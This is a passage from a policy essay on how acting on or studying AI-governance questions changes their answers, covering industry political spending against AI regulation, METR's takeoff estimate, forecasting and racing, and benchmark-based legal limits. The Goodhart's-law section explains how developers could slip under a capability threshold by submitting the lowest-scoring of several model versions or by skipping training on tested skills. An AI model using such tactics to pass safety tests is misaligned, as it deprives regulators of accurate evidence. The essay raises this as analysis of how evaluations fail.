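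Two other causes are at least as plausible. One is the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, in the 2024 elections. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reports that Leading the Future hoped to repeat that success, and the two networks share a strategist. The other is Congress's failure to stop states from passing AI laws. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after the moratorium on state AI laws failed in the Senate, and its leaders complained of a "patchwork of regulation". If SB 1047 had been enough by itself, the donors might have started the network soon after the bill reached the governor's desk, rather than almost a year later.

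SB 1047 probably affected who joined Leading the Future. Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against the bill, was an early supporter. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* also links Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against SB 1047 to the new network. The moratorium was an attempt to block bills of this kind, so SB 1047 may also have contributed indirectly. It seems most likely that the donors would have spent money on politics anyway, but that state bills gave them a reason to spend it on AI, and sooner.

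The evidence is much better for individual lawmakers. Leading the Future spent the most against Alex Bores, who had led the push for the RAISE Act. Kovacevich thinks this was partly a signal to other politicians that the network would target anyone who promoted regulation without the industry's input. Public First launched months later to counter Leading the Future, so one side's spending helped cause the other's.

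The signal does not seem to have deterred everyone. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate nomination in Utah and promised to keep working on the issue. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, pledged to pursue the same kind of regulation. But legislators who decided not to sponsor a bill don't issue statements about it, so the signal may have deterred more people than these cases suggest.

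### Whether the advertising made voters care about AI

Bores's campaign said the attacks on him had helped it. His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, told The Verge (2026) that the campaign had expected to work hard to make AI regulation a salient issue in the district, but that its opponents started doing that work for it in December. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. By May, one poll had him two points behind Lasher.

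The advertising is a good explanation for a rise like that, but it combines two effects, because a voter can learn a candidate's name without caring any more about AI. The Verge describes the attacks as a free campaign that told voters Bores existed. The rise also had other causes. Groups that favored regulation outspent Leading the Future in the race, and little-known candidates usually become better known during a campaign.

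National polling is a partial test of whether the advertising made AI more important to voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th. The political networks had been active in only about 35 elections, so their advertisements can hardly account for a rise across the whole country. Sledge points instead to anger over data centers and fear for jobs. To test the advertising directly, a pollster would have to ask voters in Bores's district and similar districts how important AI was to them before and after the advertisements ran.

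Opponents also learn from a pilot, and this race changed how they might respond to the next one. Both networks spent far less on congressional races in the general election, and Kovacevich finds it hard to see another battle like this one. The foundation therefore can't assume that a new bill's author would provoke the same response that Bores did.

### What METR's estimate changed

On the day METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. Over the next month, Anthropic delayed training its next model and members of Congress produced the strongest AI bills so far. The timing alone does not show that METR's estimate caused either.

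For Anthropic, the order of events is mostly evidence against METR's estimate having caused Amodei's decision. In September, about two months before METR published, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since the summer and that companies must slow down. Anthropic also had the underlying figures before METR did. Those figures could have led separately to METR's estimate and to Amodei's decision, which would explain why the two came close together even if neither caused the other.

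METR could still have had some influence. Its staff were interviewing Anthropic's researchers from August, and their questions may have sharpened the company's thinking before anything became public. News stories that reported the doubling alongside Amodei's calls may have made further delay embarrassing. One of the company's measures, the 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, closely fits METR's subject, but it fits Amodei's September argument equally well.

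Lawmakers had less inside knowledge, so METR's report was more likely to be news to them. According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), Wiener called the report "very concerning" the day after it came out, and said of AI development that "we need to slow this down". But he had been writing bills to regulate frontier AI since 2024, so the report gave him a new argument for a position he already held. The measures he went on to support, such as audits and a way to shut models down, were already in SB 1047.

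The new federal bills are even weaker evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members, and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's bill was older than METR's report, and a few weeks is very little time to conceive and draft the other two. Voters had also just given Democrats control of Congress.

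Members of Congress had other sources on the same danger. In the summer, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, an assessment of their argument by the think tank IFP. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for a committee to deal with automated AI research in particular. That focus is closer to METR's subject than the bills are, but it also matches the employees' letter.

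The clearest effect was on forecasters such as Davidson, who expected automation to come sooner after reading the report. METR could measure its influence on lawmakers next time by briefing their offices in random order. If it briefed 20 congressional offices in the first week and another 20 a month later, it could compare how many in each group had asked for hearings or sponsored a bill before the second group was briefed.

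### Forecasts of rapid progress and racing

Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each treats the other's defensive moves as threats and builds up its forces, until the expectation helps cause the war. Critics of AI forecasting have a similar worry, because a developer that believes its rivals are about to automate AI research has a reason to hurry, and so does a government that believes this about a foreign country.

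Forecasters who publish alarming dates usually hope that doing so will make their forecasts less likely to come true. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, warned senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence. The same forecast may lead a senator to support a slowdown and a rival developer to speed up. Suppose the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 would be 50% if nobody published a forecast. If developers react more strongly than legislators, so that each 10 points of announced probability adds 2 points to the true chance, the accurate forecast is about 63%. If legislators react more strongly, so that each 10 points subtracts 2, it is about 42%.

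The forecaster could be right in both cases, so a good record does not show that forecasting was harmless. Some of the successful predictions in *AI 2027* were about computing power and revenue, which depend partly on what investors expect. If the scenario led anyone to invest more, it helped make those predictions come true. The effect was probably small, since spending was already rising quickly before the scenario came out.

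There is little direct evidence on whether forecasts make companies race. Developers can watch one another's products, hire one another's staff and see the revenue, so a nonprofit's forecast probably gives them little extra reason to hurry. Governments know less about the companies' work and may react more to forecasts. Technical evidence could have a larger effect than any forecast date. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because the information could speed up other developers, which means it thought publishing a measurement of takeoff could hasten takeoff.

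### Limits tied to a benchmark

Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control. A benchmark becomes less useful once a legal limit is based on it, because developers then have a reason to care which side of the limit they fall on.

Suppose a law bars the release of any model that scores above 100 on some test. Half of new models have a true ability of 98 and half of 102, and a test result is typically off by about 3 points. If developers test each model once, a passing score raises the chance that the model is under the limit from 50% to 75%. Now suppose each developer trains five slightly different versions of its model and submits the one with the lowest score. Then 77% of the models over the limit will pass, and a passing score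 raises the chance that a model is under the limit to only 57%. The test has become much less informative, even though nobody has falsified a result. A developer could also make the test less informative by leaving out training on the skills it covers.

Companies face the same temptation with limits they set themselves, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Regulators can reduce the problem by running the tests themselves, keeping the tasks secret and using several measures at once. They would also have to replace the tasks regularly, which makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

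### Learning with less disturbance

The six uncertainties are not equally exposed to reflexivity.

| Uncertainty | How people change the answer by acting on it or studying it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Political receptivity | A bill alerts opponents or gets legislators used to the idea | High |
| Developer responsiveness | Companies learn which replies satisfy critics, and copy one another | High |
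| Public salience | Advertising and news coverage draw attention to AI | High in one district, low nationally |
| Takeoff speed | Forecasts and published evidence may lead developers to hurry or legislators to intervene | Moderate |
| Long-run sign | Other people's reactions are part of an action's total effect | Moderate, and hard to observe |
| Moral weight | Surveys can influence preferences, and developers shape what AI systems say about their own welfare | Low for the facts about animals |

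The most exposed questions are thus the ones that the simple sort assigns to acting. The foundation can still study them in ways that provoke less reaction. It can start with voting records, lobbying reports and campaign donations, since reading these will not lead anyone to change them, and then interview committee staff in private. Suppose interviews give an encouraging answer 70% of the time with receptive lawmakers and 35% with hostile ones. That is weaker evidence than the pilot provides, but if the interviews alert nobody, the plan is worth 2.45, compared with 1.5 for a pilot that turns a quarter of receptive legislatures hostile.

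If the foundation does need a pilot, it can run it shortly before the main campaign, so that opponents have less time to organize. If opponents turned only a tenth of receptive legislatures, the pilot plan would be worth about 2.5, the same as the interviews. The foundation can also make its forecasts conditional, for example by giving a bill a 60% chance if companies ignore it and a 35% chance if they fight it as they fought SB 1047. If opponents read that forecast and decide to fight, their decision doesn't make the forecast wrong.

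Keeping an inquiry secret reduces its effect on the answer, but outsiders can't check conclusions that rest on hidden evidence. A private inquiry may also become public, as Anthropic found when *Politico* published its draft bill. The foundation should therefore avoid putting anything in a confidential poll or draft that it wouldn't defend in public.
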